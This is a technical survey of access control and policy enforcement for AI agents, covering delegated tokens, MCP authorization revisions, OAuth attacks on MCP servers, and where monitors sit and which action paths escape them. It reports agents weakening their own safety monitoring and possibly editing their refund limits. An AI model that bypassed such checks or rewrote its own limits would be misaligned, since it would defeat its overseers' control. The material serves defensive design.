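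Muruaga's system also tries to stop harmful combinations of permitted actions, such as reading a confidential document and then emailing it to an outsider. The shop declares which kinds of action must not occur together, and the system checks each request against what the agent has already done in the session.

Muruaga tested this by assuming that the model had already failed to resist prompt injection. The test software inserted the attacker's tool call directly after the agent's first legitimate one. In AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do office and banking tasks while reading planted instructions, the success rate of data theft fell from 75–100% to zero in all four domains. The system also blocked all 544 data-stealing cases in a second benchmark, InjecAgent. A further check, which compared each action with a task declared at the start, reduced the success rate of destructive attacks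 from 38.6% to 4.0% and of manipulation from 90.5% to 12.1%.

The zeros depend on a complete list of forbidden combinations, which is easier to write for a benchmark with known attacks than for a real company. The system also leaves the arguments of each call for other software to check, so it might allow a $900 refund because refunds are a permitted kind of action. The agents' completion rate for legitimate tasks fell by 8.6 percentage points in one setting and 13.9 in the other, which for a support team could mean many tickets returning to human staff.

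### Narrowing a credential without asking the issuer

With token exchange, the coordinator must contact the sign-on system each time it needs a narrower token for a sub-agent. Macaroons and Biscuits are credentials that the holder can narrow without contacting that system.

A macaroon carries a list of conditions and a code that protects the list. The issuer computes the first code from the macaroon's identifier and a secret key. To add a condition, the holder computes a new code from the old code and the text of the condition, then passes on only the new code. The coordinator could add "order 4417 only" and "at most $80" before handing the macaroon to the refund agent. The refund agent can add conditions in the same way, but it can't remove the coordinator's, because it would need an earlier code that it never received. The gateway has the issuer's secret key, so it can repeat the calculation.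 It accepts the call if the codes match and the call meets every condition.

*AIP* (Prakash, 2026), a proposal for an agent identity protocol, points out that every service that checks a macaroon needs the secret, and any service with the secret can forge new macaroons. This weakness hardly matters if only the shop's own gateway checks them, but it matters a great deal if a delivery company must check them too. Biscuits avoid the problem by using public-key signatures, which a service can verify without being able to produce them. Each holder adds a signed block of restrictions, written in a small logic language, and can't alter the earlier blocks.

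Prakash built the proposed protocol on Biscuits and measured its overhead. Each handover added 340 to 380 bytes, and checking a chain of five took less than a millisecond. In a test with several agents running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, the protocol added 2.35 milliseconds, or 0.086% of the total time.

Those figures weaken the speed argument for offline credentials. They imply that the whole task took about 2.7 seconds, with almost none of that spent on identity checks. A central exchange that took 50 milliseconds would have added less than 2%. Offline narrowing is more useful when the coordinator can't reach the sign-on system, or when it starts hundreds of short-lived sub-agents at once.

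Central exchange makes access easier to withdraw because the sign-on system processes every handover and can refuse the next one. South calls revocation largely unsolved for offline credentials. If Dana withdraws the coordinator's access, the coordinator may already have passed narrowed copies of its credential to agents that the sign-on system has no record of. South proposes credentials that work only for a fixed number of operations, which would limit the damage before a withdrawal takes effect. But the gateway can enforce a limit such as "one refund" only if it counts each use of the credential, so the shop would still need a central record.

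### Extending OAuth or designing a new protocol

The case for extending OAuth is that companies already use it. NIST argues that they can issue short-lived, tightly scoped tokens for a single service today, and that existing standards address the old identity mistakes agents are repeating. Kumar and colleagues found that the sign-on products they used already supported the standards well. South warns that if each vendor invents its own kind of agent identity, an agent that works across several products will need several identities, each with different weaknesses. Identity vendors such as Microsoft and Okta had already started doing this in 2025 with separate products for agents.

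Supporters of a new protocol object that under OAuth, each company needs its own authorization server, the system that issues tokens, and two companies must arrange to trust each other's servers before their agents can cooperate. They also object that only the server can narrow a token's permissions. South, who favors building on existing standards, agrees that current OAuth may fall short when agents cross company boundaries, work long after the user has left, or serve several people at once.

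Token exchange can record the original chain of authority through nested actors, so Prakash goes too far in claiming that it leaves no record. Prakash also compares eleven approaches on seven properties. The new protocol has all seven, and no rival scores above four. The properties closely match the new protocol's features, so the perfect score isn't good evidence that companies need all seven.

Otsuka and colleagues go further, arguing that designers can't derive agent identity from systems built for humans and must start from first principles. They reason that people have stable bodies and legal standing, while a company can copy an agent, change its instructions, and get different behavior from it on the same input. But their own review rates SPIFFE, which was designed for software from the start, as ready for production. Unpredictable behavior is also no reason to prefer a new credential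 format, because no credential can guarantee what its holder will do.

OAuth with token exchange already meets the shop's needs, because its agent works behind one gateway for one company's staff. The case for a new protocol is stronger once the agent has to deal with agents that the shop's sign-on system can't identify, such as a supplier's or a delivery company's.

### Where the standards stand

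South's paper, published in October 2025, is a survey and a call for further work, not a specification. The following March, the OpenID Foundation (2026) told NIST that agents expect detailed results from identity infrastructure that is "still maturing in its use and deployment".

NIST's cybersecurity center, the NCCoE, had by then opened its own project. A February concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), proposed to demonstrate how companies could apply OAuth, SPIFFE and related standards to agents. The first phase would cover agents inside a company and exclude agents from untrusted outside sources. The paper asked for comments by 2 April and received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026).

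NIST has since published mostly guidance. It published a post on old identity mistakes in August, and in September NIST (2026) finalized general guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse. Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026) followed in October. In mid-November, NCCoE's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (which now uses "SI", for "super intelligence", in place of "AI"), had a summary of the comments and a request for more. The demonstration was still being planned, so a team building an agent now has no worked NIST example to copy.

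At the IETF, several groups are working on parts of the problem. Prakash reviewed the drafts available in early 2026:

| Draft | What it addresses | Limitation that Prakash found |
|---|---|---|
| AIMS | An overall model that combines existing standards | Authorization section still marked "TODO Security" |
| WIMSE draft for agents | A credential that ties an agent to its owner | Doesn't cover chains of several agents |
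| Agentic JWT | Agent details inside a signed token | The holder can't narrow the token |
| SCIM for agents | Creating and removing agent accounts | Doesn't control what an agent does while running |
| Transaction Tokens for Agents | Carrying the user's and agent's names between services | Doesn't define how permissions narrow |

NIST's August post describes the wider work on Transaction Tokens more favorably, as a way to help ensure that permissions narrow at each handover. NIST may have been describing the aim of the work, or the drafts may have changed after Prakash reviewed them.

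Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, reports that agent identity was a recurring theme in November at IETF 127 in San Francisco. The OAuth and WIMSE groups discussed it, and a separate session dealt with delegation and tracing what agents do. Flanagan also asks what identifying an agent reveals about the person behind it. A token that names Dana in every system she uses makes audits easier, but it also makes Dana easier to track.

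### Why identity is hard to add later

If the support agent has run for a year on a shared key, the shop can't fix this by issuing the agent a better token, because the payment company accepts its own keys and can't process a token that names Dana and an agent. South proposes a gateway that checks the detailed token, then attaches the old key and forwards the call.

This works, but only the gateway enforces the narrow permissions. The key it uses still has all its old permissions, and the payment company's log still shows the same account for every refund. If a copy of the key remains in the agent's old configuration file, the agent can bypass the new identity system, so the shop has to replace the key after the move and give the new one only to the gateway.

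The translation also creates a risk. Kumar and colleagues warn about a gateway that accepts a request from any employee and forwards it with a powerful service account, which gives anyone who can reach the tool the account's full rights. Security engineers call this a confused deputy, meaning a program that someone with less authority can use to do things they aren't allowed to do themselves. The gateway must therefore check that Dana is allowed to use the refund account before it attaches the key, and log both Dana and the account.

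Kumar and colleagues reached this design in stages. They first built logins for people, then added accounts for unattended automation, then moved authentication out of the individual servers and into the gateway, and finally added tokens that name both user and agent. They say the difficult part was organizational, because every server team had to give up its own login method and route calls through the gateway, and the identity team had to switch on token exchange, which nobody had needed before. They describe only one deployment and don't measure how many incidents the gateway prevented, but they report that a security reviewer could find out with one query what every agent had done for every user in a month.

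The permissions also cause trouble because companies granted them with people in mind. Dana's $500 limit is reasonable for someone who handles forty tickets a day and would notice if half of them asked for the maximum, but an agent that inherits it might handle thousands. NIST adds that people accumulate rights they no longer need as they change jobs, and that agents may try unexpected routes to a goal. An agent looking for a way to finish a task could discover in seconds that an employee's old role still allows edits to supplier records, which the employee may never have noticed.

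The shop could start again with a narrow set of permissions, but it doesn't know which ones the agent needs. Booth and colleagues' open questions include how to establish least privilege when nobody can fully predict at deployment what an agent will do. The obvious method is to record which permissions the agent uses over a few weeks and remove the rest. This requires giving the agent its own identity first, because records for a shared key don't separate its calls from those of other programs.

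Even then, a few weeks of records will miss rare but legitimate work, such as refunds after a product recall. They may also include things the agent should never have done, and a policy built from them would continue to allow those actions. The fall in completed tasks in Muruaga's tests gives some idea of how much work tight limits can block, though the drop in a real shop could be larger or smaller. A team that removes permissions gradually and sends refused requests to an employee will learn which permissions the agent still needs with less disruption than a team that removes them all on the same day.

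## How authorization was added to the Model Context Protocol after its release

Kumar and colleagues added identity checks inside one company, where every server team eventually routed its calls through the same gateway. The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) had a harder job adding authorization, because unrelated developers had already built the protocol into their own software, which the maintainers couldn't change.

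An MCP server offers agents tools, such as the shop's order lookup. An MCP client is the part of the agent's harness that connects to the server.

### November 2024: no authorization

In the first specification, the Model Context Protocol project (2024) wrote that authentication and authorization were "not currently part of the core MCP specification". Clients and servers could agree on their own scheme.

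That was reasonable for a local server, which the harness starts on the user's own computer and outsiders can't reach over the network. But anyone who finds the address of a server on the open web can send it requests. The first specification already included a way to connect over HTTP, the web's ordinary protocol, so the gap existed from the start, although Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, attributes the later problems partly to web connections having come after the local design.

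### March 2025: OAuth for web servers

Four months later, the Model Context Protocol project (2025) added an authorization framework based on OAuth 2.1. A client that calls a protected server without a token gets an error, opens a login page in the user's browser, receives a one-time code, and exchanges it for a token. A mechanism called PKCE stops anyone who intercepts only the code from using it. The client generates a secret, sends a value derived from it at the start of the login, and must present the secret itself to redeem the code.

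To adopt the framework, server developers had to reject calls that lacked a valid token, and client developers had to build the browser login. Adoption was optional. In the March text, the Model Context Protocol project (2025) used "SHOULD", which marks a recommendation in a specification, and still allowed custom schemes. But *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes OAuth as mandatory for web servers from this revision.

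### June 2025: tokens that name their recipient

OAuth still left a risk for agents that use several servers. Suppose the support agent connects to the shop's refund server and to an outside parcel tracker, and both accept tokens from the same sign-on system. If a token doesn't specify which server it is for, a dishonest operator of the tracker can take the token the agent sends and present it to the refund server, which accepts it because the signature is genuine.

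In June 2025, the Model Context Protocol project (2025) required clients to name the server they want a token for, to stop malicious servers from obtaining tokens meant for others. The sign-on system writes that name into the token as its audience, the same field that limits a token in OAuth token exchange. The refund server can then reject any token issued for the tracker. This protection depends on the client, the sign-on system and the refund server each doing its part, so a refund server that never checks the audience gains no protection.

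The same revision classified MCP servers as "resource servers", which accept tokens but can leave another system to issue them, so the shop can keep logins in its existing sign-on system. Server developers had to publish a file listing where clients can get a token, and check that each token was issued for their server. Client developers had to read that file and name the intended server when requesting a token. Authorization remained "OPTIONAL" in the June text (Model Context Protocol project, 2025), so a server without it still complied.

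### November 2025: a different way to register clients

Before a program can send people to an OAuth login page, the authorization server needs an ID for the program and the redirect address where it will send the user and a one-time code after login. Developers usually register these by hand. IETF slides include MCP clients among the cases where this is impossible, because a client may connect to a server whose operator has never heard of it.

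Since March, MCP had used dynamic client registration (DCR), in which the client asks the authorization server to create an ID on the spot. According to the Model Context Protocol project, the people running those servers had to manage a client database that could grow without limit and decide when each entry should expire. Many login providers, including Google and GitHub, never supported DCR, according to the vendor Alpic.

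DCR also let anyone register a client anonymously. Zhou and colleagues describe an attacker who registers a client with a redirect address on the attacker's own site and receives a genuine client ID. The attacker then sends an employee a link to the real login page. When the employee logs in and approves the request, the authorization server sends the code to the attacker, who exchanges it for a token. PKCE doesn't help, because the attacker started the login and holds the secret that PKCE checks. Zhou and colleagues found that 114 of the 119 servers they tested accepted any redirect address from an anonymous client.

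The November revision made Client ID Metadata Documents the preferred way for clients to identify themselves. The client's developer hosts a small file listing the client's name and permitted redirect addresses, and the file's web address serves as the client's ID. The protocol requires the authorization server to check that the ID in the file matches the file's address and that the login redirects to a listed address. These checks prevent an attacker from using a well-known application's ID with a redirect address on the attacker's own site.

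The attacker can still publish a file on their own domain. Whether that works depends on the authorization server, because the Model Context Protocol proposal lets it accept any domain or only trusted ones. Desktop clients are also vulnerable because their redirect address points to the user's computer, where a malicious program could intercept the authorization code. A clear consent page helps the user notice this, but 72 of the 119 servers didn't show the redirect address.

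Client developers now had to host a file, and authorization server operators had to fetch and check it. Those who did neither could keep using Dynamic Client Registration (DCR). In January, Stack Overflow (2026) still described the June version as more widely implemented than the November one.

### June 2026: central approval by a company

With an ordinary OAuth login, each employee connects to each server separately. The enterprise-managed authorization extension of June 2026 lets a company manage these connections centrally through its login system. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) describes how this works in Anthropic's own products. An administrator authorizes a server once, employees inherit access through their existing groups in the login system, and Claude connects them to the server when they first log in.

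The shop's administrator could approve the refund server for the support group, which would give access to Dana but not to the warehouse staff. This saves Dana a login, but it makes the administrator's choice of group more important, because no employee has to approve the connection afterwards. The extension only controls who can reach a server, so the shop still has to enforce the $100 refund limit elsewhere. Existing clients and servers also have to add support for the extension, because extensions are optional.

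### July 2026: stricter checks and breaking changes

In May, the Model Context Protocol project (2026) locked a release candidate with six proposals to tighten authorization. The most important deals with mix-up attacks. When a client has logins under way with several authorization servers, a dishonest server can trick the client into handing over a code that an honest server issued. Clients must now compare the issuer named in a login response with the one they recorded when the login began. But naming the issuer is only recommended ("SHOULD") for authorization servers, so a response without it can still pass. The maintainers expect a future version to make clients reject such responses.

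Existing clients must now also keep the credentials from each authorization server separate, and register again if an MCP server moves to a different authorization server. During Dynamic Client Registration, they must declare whether they are web or native applications. Some authorization servers had assumed that clients were web applications and rejected desktop and command-line programs whose redirect addresses pointed to the user's own computer.

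The final change log from the Model Context Protocol project (2026) matches the draft on these points. It also formally deprecates DCR, a change the May announcement had not mentioned. The draft registration rules had marked DCR as deprecated by early June, and the mid-July draft of Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* also listed the deprecation. DCR still works, and according to Model Context Protocol's *Deprecated Features* (2026), the maintainers can remove it no earlier than the first revision released on or after 28 July 2027.

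Most of the disruption from the July revision came from changes other than its authorization rules. The maintainers removed the opening handshake and the session identifier so that any copy of a server could answer any request. Developers whose servers kept a user's state under that identifier now had to pass an explicit reference with each call. Those who had built on the experimental Tasks feature, which was for long-running work, also had to migrate. A team that adopted the revision for its authorization rules had to deal with these changes too.

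### What deployed servers do

Two surveys measured how servers on the public internet handle authentication. Both collected their data before the July revision, so neither measures its effect.

| | Zhou and colleagues, May 2026 | Padilla, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Where candidates came from | Two search engines for internet-connected systems | Eleven sources, including scanners, code sites and MCP directories |
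| Servers in the result | 7,973 live servers | 414 tested, out of 640 confirmed |
| No authentication | 3,233 (40.55%) | Not separated from static keys in the main result |
| Static token or API key | 2,312 (29.00%) | Not separated from no authentication in the main result |
| OAuth | 2,428 (30.45%) | 34 (8.2%) |
| Total without OAuth | 5,545 (69.55%) | 380 (91.8%) |

The 40.55% figure counts only servers that required no credential, while the 91.8% figure also includes servers that required a static key, so the difference between them doesn't show that security collapsed over the summer. Padilla obscures this distinction by calling the 91.8% "unauthenticated" in the discussion. In the study's scan of 21 July, 106 of 464 confirmed servers, or 23%, exposed tools without requiring any credential.

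Even the two totals without OAuth aren't comparable, because Padilla excluded servers that answered the first probe with an authentication error, which removed many of the servers most likely to use OAuth. Adding the samples would also count some servers twice, since both studies searched FOFA and Shodan. The population also changes quickly. Three days later, 193 of those 464 servers had disappeared. Neither survey covers servers on private networks, where a company would probably put its refund tools.

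A server with no authentication can comply with the specification, because authorization is optional, so the surveys don't show that most of these servers break the rules. The danger depends on what a server offers. Zhou and colleagues checked a random sample of the open servers and found that most were tests or demonstrations. But one was an internal customer database that let anyone query more than 5,000 records, including customers' names, phone numbers and physical addresses.

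Servers with OAuth had problems too. All 119 that Zhou and colleagues tested had at least one flaw, and 81 let a client skip or weaken PKCE. These servers are not typical of OAuth servers in general, because the researchers tested only those that offered DCR and had to leave out 316 protected by strict company access controls.

### Why later rules reached so few servers

Publishing a new revision does not update servers that are already running. According to the project's release notes, as reproduced on openclaweco's *MCP* page, the previous version may remain in use "for an undetermined amount of time". The shop's agent could follow every rule in the July text and still connect to a server whose developer last updated it in early 2025.

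Padilla reports that the usual setup command creates new web servers without authentication, and compares this to Elasticsearch and Redis, two data stores that once shipped with open network access. Padilla recommends turning OAuth on by default for web servers, so that developers have to switch it off deliberately. This would probably protect more new servers than another optional rule would, but it wouldn't secure servers already online.

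The maintainers also had to choose between closing a weakness and keeping old software working. They deprecated DCR instead of removing it in July, so authorization servers can keep accepting anonymous registrations for at least a year after the deprecation. Removing it then would have cut clients off from every authorization server that supported DCR but not its replacement.

There is a good case for having started simply, because a developer connecting a program to files on the same computer had little use for OAuth, and requiring it would have made the protocol harder to try. Anthropic reported in July 2026 that monthly downloads of MCP's development kits had passed 400 million, four times the level at the start of the year. That figure includes repeated installations, so it doesn't show how many people use MCP, and nobody can know how far the protocol would have spread with stricter rules.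 But its popularity gave login providers and software companies a reason to help repair it. The maintainers published their proposals and change logs, and the IETF's OAuth group adopted the draft standard behind the new client files.

This defense is stronger for local servers than for web servers. In March 2025, when there were fewer web servers to change, the maintainers could have required authorization for them and exempted local servers. Developers of public demonstrations would have had to opt out, which seems minor compared with an exposed customer database.

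The shop can check its own MCP servers without knowing which revision their developers followed. It can call the refund server with no token, call it again with a valid token issued for a different server, and try to register an unknown client whose redirect address is on an unrelated site. The refund server should refuse both calls, and the authorization server should refuse the registration.

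## Placing a policy check so that every action passes through it

A refund server that rejects bad tokens can't stop a refund that never reaches it, such as one from an old function in the harness that still calls the payment company directly.

Complete mediation therefore depends on the enforcement point, the place where software checks an action and can refuse it before it takes effect. *Metis* (2026), a paper on checking the actions of tool-using agents, points out that an agent can often produce the same effect through tools with different checks, and concludes that a gate has to report which paths it covers.

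### Four places to put a check

A gateway sits between the harness and the tools. It receives the whole refund request, including the order number and the amount, so it can enforce a $100 limit. It cannot check actions that the harness takes by another route.

A gateway is easy to install if the tools already run as web services, because the developer only has to change the address the harness calls. If a tool is a function inside the harness, the developer must first turn it into a separate service. The check adds little delay. *Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) reports a test of the Faramesh company's own decision service on one workstation, in which half the decisions took 2.24 milliseconds or less and 95% took under 10 milliseconds, excluding network time.

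The harness may also have its own permission system. Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI, for example, have permission modes that determine which tool calls may run. Because the harness handles every tool call, this check covers tools both on the same machine and on the web. It can also use the context of the session, such as which ticket the agent is working on. But it checks only the request to run a function, not what the function's code does afterwards. It takes little work to turn on, but a company with agents on three harnesses will have three sets of permissions to maintain.

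A policy engine inside the agent's process is a library that applies written rules just before a tool runs. It covers the same calls as the permission system, and developers can reuse its rules with other frameworks. It is very fast because nothing crosses a network. Its weakness is that it shares memory and permissions with the program it is supposed to restrict.

Programs must go through the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open a file, start another program or use the network. A check there applies whichever tool or script made the request. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) implements such a check for Linux with eBPF, a mechanism for running small programs inside the kernel. One of its sample rules blocks a code commit until the tests have passed, even when the commit comes from a script rather than a tool call.

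However, the kernel has little information about what an action means. When the refund function contacts the payment company, the kernel can identify the program and the address, but the amount is inside an encrypted message, so the kernel cannot distinguish a refund of $80 from one of $900.

Zheng and colleagues surveyed instruction files in 64 software projects and found 1,361 rules for coding agents. A kernel check could in principle enforce 45% of them. Another 38% depended on the contents of files, which ActPlane doesn't inspect, and the remaining 17% concerned things like explaining one's reasoning. A support agent's rules are mostly about amounts and customers, so the kernel could probably enforce a smaller share of them.

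The kernel is also the hardest place to install a check. The company needs administrator rights on the machine that runs the agent, which customers of a hosted platform often don't have. Zheng and colleagues found that ActPlane slowed agent tasks by 1.9% and a heavy software build by up to 8.4%. Compatibility can be a bigger problem. When another research team tried ActPlane on three versions of the Linux kernel, it loaded on only one.

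Some newer designs try to give low-level checks more context. *AgentBouncer* (2026) intercepts system calls, the requests that programs make to the kernel, and sends unfamiliar ones to a language model along with the agent's task and current tool call. The model judges whether the system call is necessary and safe. This gives the check the context it lacked, but the decision then depends on a model that nobody can verify in the way Anderson required.

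*Kairos* (2026) runs the agent in an isolated environment and puts the monitor outside it, on the only channel in or out. As long as the isolation has no other opening, the monitor covers the agent's actions whichever interface the agent uses. It can also hold some changes before releasing them.

### Measuring what each placement covers

*guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, November 2026) compares these placements. It lists 15 paths by which a model's output can lead to an effect, such as a call to a web tool, a direct network connection or a task handed to another agent, and defines eight placements, including one with no control. For each of the 120 combinations, it reports whether the action would pass through a check.

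| Placement | Paths certain to be checked, out of 15 | What the check can inspect |
|---|---|---|
| No control | 0 | Nothing |
| Gateway for web tools | 1 | Full contents of the calls it receives |
| The same gateway, with other outgoing connections blocked | 1, and the block stops another | Full contents of the calls it receives |
| Gateway for all tool servers, with other outgoing connections blocked | 3, and the block stops another | Full contents of the calls it receives |
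| Harness's permission system | 5 | Tool name, arguments and session |
| Harness's permission system plus a gateway | 5 | All of the above |
| Policy engine in the agent's process | 5 | Values of the arguments |
| Kernel | 13 | Files, network addresses and which program started which |

Whether the harness's check covers some other paths depends on the setup. For example, it covers a sub-agent only if the sub-agent uses the same harness or inherits its settings.

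Adding a gateway to the harness's permission system gives the shop more information about each web call but doesn't add any paths. Five paths escape every placement below the kernel:

- file and network operations that the harness's own code carries out directly
- requests to a helper program on the same machine
- jobs that the agent gives to a scheduler
- programs that keep running after the tool call ends
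- requests that a tool server sends back to the harness

Even the kernel position covers scheduled jobs only if the eventual job runs where the kernel check can observe it.

These counts don't measure risk, because they give every path equal weight. If an agent can issue refunds only through one web server, a gateway that covers that path covers every refund. The list of fifteen paths may also be incomplete. Toyoda and colleagues compiled it by comparing their own proposals with those of two AI models until they agreed, but they could all have missed the same path.

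The table's entry for policy engines also understates what some products can do. It implies that these engines can't inspect a tool's name, but the paper elsewhere describes Progent, which it puts in this group, as applying rules to both tool names and arguments.

The researchers then tested the analysis on real software by replaying the same 15 actions under each placement. They used no language model, so that every run was identical. A separate sensor recorded what happened in the kernel, and they compared its records with the control's log of decisions. They counted a reported refusal only when the kernel records showed no sign of the action. Before each run, they confirmed that the control could refuse a forbidden action, because a gateway that was still starting up would have made the coverage look worse than it was.

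The 15 actions in this test exercised only four of the 15 paths. Seven of the actions were tool calls, and the other eight involved files, programs, network connections and credentials. The results for the four tested paths matched the analysis, but the conclusions about the other 11 are still based only on the analysis.

With the harness's permission system and a gateway both running, all seven tool calls passed through a check, but the other eight actions took effect without one. ActPlane, the only kernel product in the test, checked seven of those eight actions and refused one of the seven. It missed the eighth, a network action, and all seven tool calls. According to the analysis, a check in the kernel can cover 13 of the 15 paths, but ActPlane missed eight because it can check only the kinds of request its developers wrote hooks for.

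Toyoda and colleagues recommend combining a check in the harness with one in the kernel. Their results support this, although they didn't test the combination. On these 15 actions, ActPlane and the harness's check would together have missed only one. The kernel check would still have little information about the actions that only it covered.

The study measured only coverage, not whether the rules stop attacks, so a gateway that approved every $900 refund would still get a perfect score for those calls.

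### Whether retrofitting is already solved

In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (June 2026), Narisetty, Kore and colleagues reviewed seven systems that enforce rules outside the model, and wrote that deploying them onto existing agents is "at least in prototype, already solved". They cite as evidence Progent, which can run as a proxy without changes to the agent's internals, and FORGE, a rule-based monitor that also leaves the agent unmodified. They think researchers should worry more about attackers who know the defense and tailor their attacks to it.

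In their own comparison, however, only Progent and FORGE attach to an unmodified agent. RTBAS does so partly, and the other four systems require developers to rebuild the agent or change how it plans. For instance, developers have to rewrite an agent to use CaMeL, which tracks where each piece of data came from and who may read it.

The comparison also suggests a trade-off between attaching a check to an existing agent and preventing leaks of confidential data. Narisetty and colleagues rate Progent and FORGE as giving only partial protection against such leaks. They credit only CaMeL, FIDES and RTBAS with covering them, and none of these three attaches fully to an existing agent. A plausible reason is that a monitor that receives one finished tool call at a time may have no record of where the text in it came from. A business that wants to stop its agent from emailing one customer's address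 to another may therefore still have to rebuild part of the agent.

Toyoda and colleagues classify both Progent and FORGE as policy engines that run inside the agent's process, a placement that covers five of the 15 paths. They based this classification on documentation and tested neither system. If it is right, both could work as described and still leave many of an agent's actions unchecked.

How much this matters depends on the agent. In AgentDojo, the benchmark behind Progent's best-known results, an agent can act only through the tools it receives, so checking every tool call covers every action. Narisetty and colleagues are nearly right about a support agent with four tools and no shell, which is close to that situation, but much less so about a coding agent that writes and runs its own scripts.

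Measurements like guardscope's partly address Anderson's objection to piecemeal retrofitting because they show a team which of its agent's known paths lack a check, though the team still has to close those gaps.

### Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit

Vendors also promise an easy retrofit. When Microsoft released a free, open-source set of packages in April, its *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* (2026) said that adding governance "doesn't require rewriting agent code". According to mosiddi's *Agent Governance Toolkit* (2026), a post on Microsoft's open-source blog, it typically takes "a few lines of configuration".

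The claim is fair as far as installation goes. The toolkit uses extension points that frameworks already offer, such as callbacks in LangChain. A code sample from Microsoft (2026) adds the toolkit to a loan assistant by listing four components in the agent's setup, without changing the agent's instructions or tools. The assistant has three tools, but the list of allowed tools leaves out the one that approves small loans.

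The launch post says the toolkit's policy engine intercepts every action before it runs. It also compares the engine to an operating-system kernel, and the package is named agent-os-kernel. However, Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* describes the toolkit as "application-layer middleware" and recommends running it on top of containers and network restrictions. The kernel comparison and the package name could easily lead a buyer to assume the engine has a kernel's wide coverage.

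The toolkit can also run as a gateway in front of MCP tool servers. Microsoft's *Securing MCP* presents this as a remedy for the protocol's lack of a built-in point for checking calls against policy. Toyoda and colleagues tested version 3.7.0 in this role. On its own, it recorded decisions only for web tool calls. Coverage improved when the researchers blocked direct network connections and routed local tool servers through the gateway. The toolkit stayed the same, so the improvement came entirely from changes to the surrounding system. Most of those changes could not be made with a few lines in the agent's configuration.

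The toolkit can also run without enforcing anything. According to Microsoft's page on limitations, it allows every action if no policies are loaded, and a dashboard may still show the agent as "governed". This fits poorly with the launch post's advice to make security the default. The toolkit does fail closed, meaning that it refuses the action, if a policy check hits an error. It also has a strict mode that refuses anything the rules don't explicitly permit, which is the sensible setting for an agent that handles money. The included rules are samples, and mosiddi warns that customers must review and adapt them before production use.

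The toolkit also doesn't track or withdraw the credentials an agent holds, so the old payment key still works after the shop installs the toolkit. Its logs can show that the toolkit allowed a refund call, but not whether the payment company moved the money.

Speed is unlikely to be a problem. Microsoft says that checking a rule inside a single process takes under 0.1 milliseconds, and that each exchange between agents on a distributed system takes 5 to 50 milliseconds.

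Maintenance may take more work than installation. *Agent Governance Toolkit*, an assessment by the consultancy Rubinlake, describes the packages as still in public preview. It reports that version 4.0.0 merged 45 Python packages into five, so teams that adopted an earlier version should expect some migration work. Version 4.0.0 is also newer than the version guardscope tested, and its coverage may differ.

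### Keeping the controls out of the agent's reach

A well-placed check is useless if the agent can change it, and an agent can do so without any hostile goal. Suppose the support agent is told to clear a backlog of refunds, and the gateway keeps refusing the larger ones. If the agent can edit the file that contains the $100 limit, it may treat the limit as a fault to repair. OpenAI reported in October that agents had weakened its internal safety monitoring while carrying out routine tasks (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026).

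An instruction not to touch the settings has the same weakness as any other instruction in the prompt, so the shop has to deny the agent permission to change the rules, the program that enforces them, the log, and the alerts that tell staff when something is wrong.

In ActPlane, for example, a privileged program loads the company's rules into the kernel before the agent starts, and the agent can't change them. The agent can add rules that restrict itself further, which is useful because many rules depend on details of the task. If an attacker takes over the agent, those extra rules may disappear, but the company's rules remain. ActPlane gives this protection to any rule loaded before the agent starts, whoever wrote it, so the order of loading is important.

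Microsoft's toolkit gives each agent a trust score, and new agents earn more privileges as their scores rise. In the scheme that mosiddi describes, an agent with a score of 900 or more out of 1,000 has full system access and "can modify policies". An agent could therefore behave well for months and then gain the power to rewrite its own limits. Companies can change these levels, and the shop should set them so that no agent can reach the top one.

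The shop could keep the gateway's rules in an account that the support agent can't access and require a person to approve every change. The same restriction has to apply to any coding agents its developers use, because one with write access to the rules could loosen the refund limit while fixing something else.

### Closing the other routes for the support agent

The support agent originally ran all four tools as functions inside the harness, so a gateway would have checked none of them. Suppose the shop has since moved order lookups and refunds to web servers behind a gateway. Tickets now come from a tool server that the harness starts on the same machine, and email is still a function in the harness.

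| Action | Does the gateway check it? | What the shop still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Look up an order | Yes | Make the order database accept logins only from the lookup server |
| Issue a refund | Yes | Take the payment key away from the harness |
| Read a ticket | No, the call stays on the same machine | Route the ticket server through the gateway |
| Send an email | No, the function contacts the mail server itself | Move email to a server behind the gateway and take the mail password away from the harness |

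After these changes, the gateway checks all four actions when the agent performs them in the intended way. The shop also has to make sure that the agent can't perform them any other way.

Credentials are the best place to start, because the payment company will reject any request without a valid key. As in the move to a separate agent identity, the shop should replace the old payment key and mail password instead of moving them, and give the new ones only to the servers that need them.

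The tool servers must also reject requests that haven't been through the gateway. In Fatmi's design, the checking service signs each action it approves, and the tool runs an action only if its signature matches. An approval for an $80 refund on order 4417 therefore won't work for any other amount or order. In Fatmi's test, the tools rejected all 10,000 calls sent to them directly.

Fatmi calls the design "non-bypassable", but the paper's coverage score casts doubt on this. The score falls below 1 only when some actions run without a valid approval, and in normal operation it was 0.9993. Fatmi attributes the gap to deliberate faults and malformed requests in the test, but that doesn't explain why those actions ran. The payment company also won't check the shop's signatures, so this method works only if the shop's refund server alone holds the payment key.

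Network access needs its own restriction. The machine that runs the harness should be able to connect only to the gateway and the model provider. In guardscope's tests, blocking all other outgoing connections stopped both direct network actions, and the kernel records confirmed this.

*Stop Means Stop* (2026) explains why such a block is better than asking developers to put a wrapper, a piece of checking code, around every tool. The operating system refuses a tool's network connection even if somebody forgot to wrap that tool. The paper recommends relying on wrappers only where the operating system can't enforce the rule, and automatically searching the code there for unwrapped tools.

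A network block doesn't cover files and programs on the same machine. The support agent doesn't need a shell, a scheduler or background programs, so the shop can run it in a container without them. This removes several ways to bypass a gateway, so the shop doesn't have to monitor them. A coding agent needs many of these abilities, so a kernel check is more worthwhile there.

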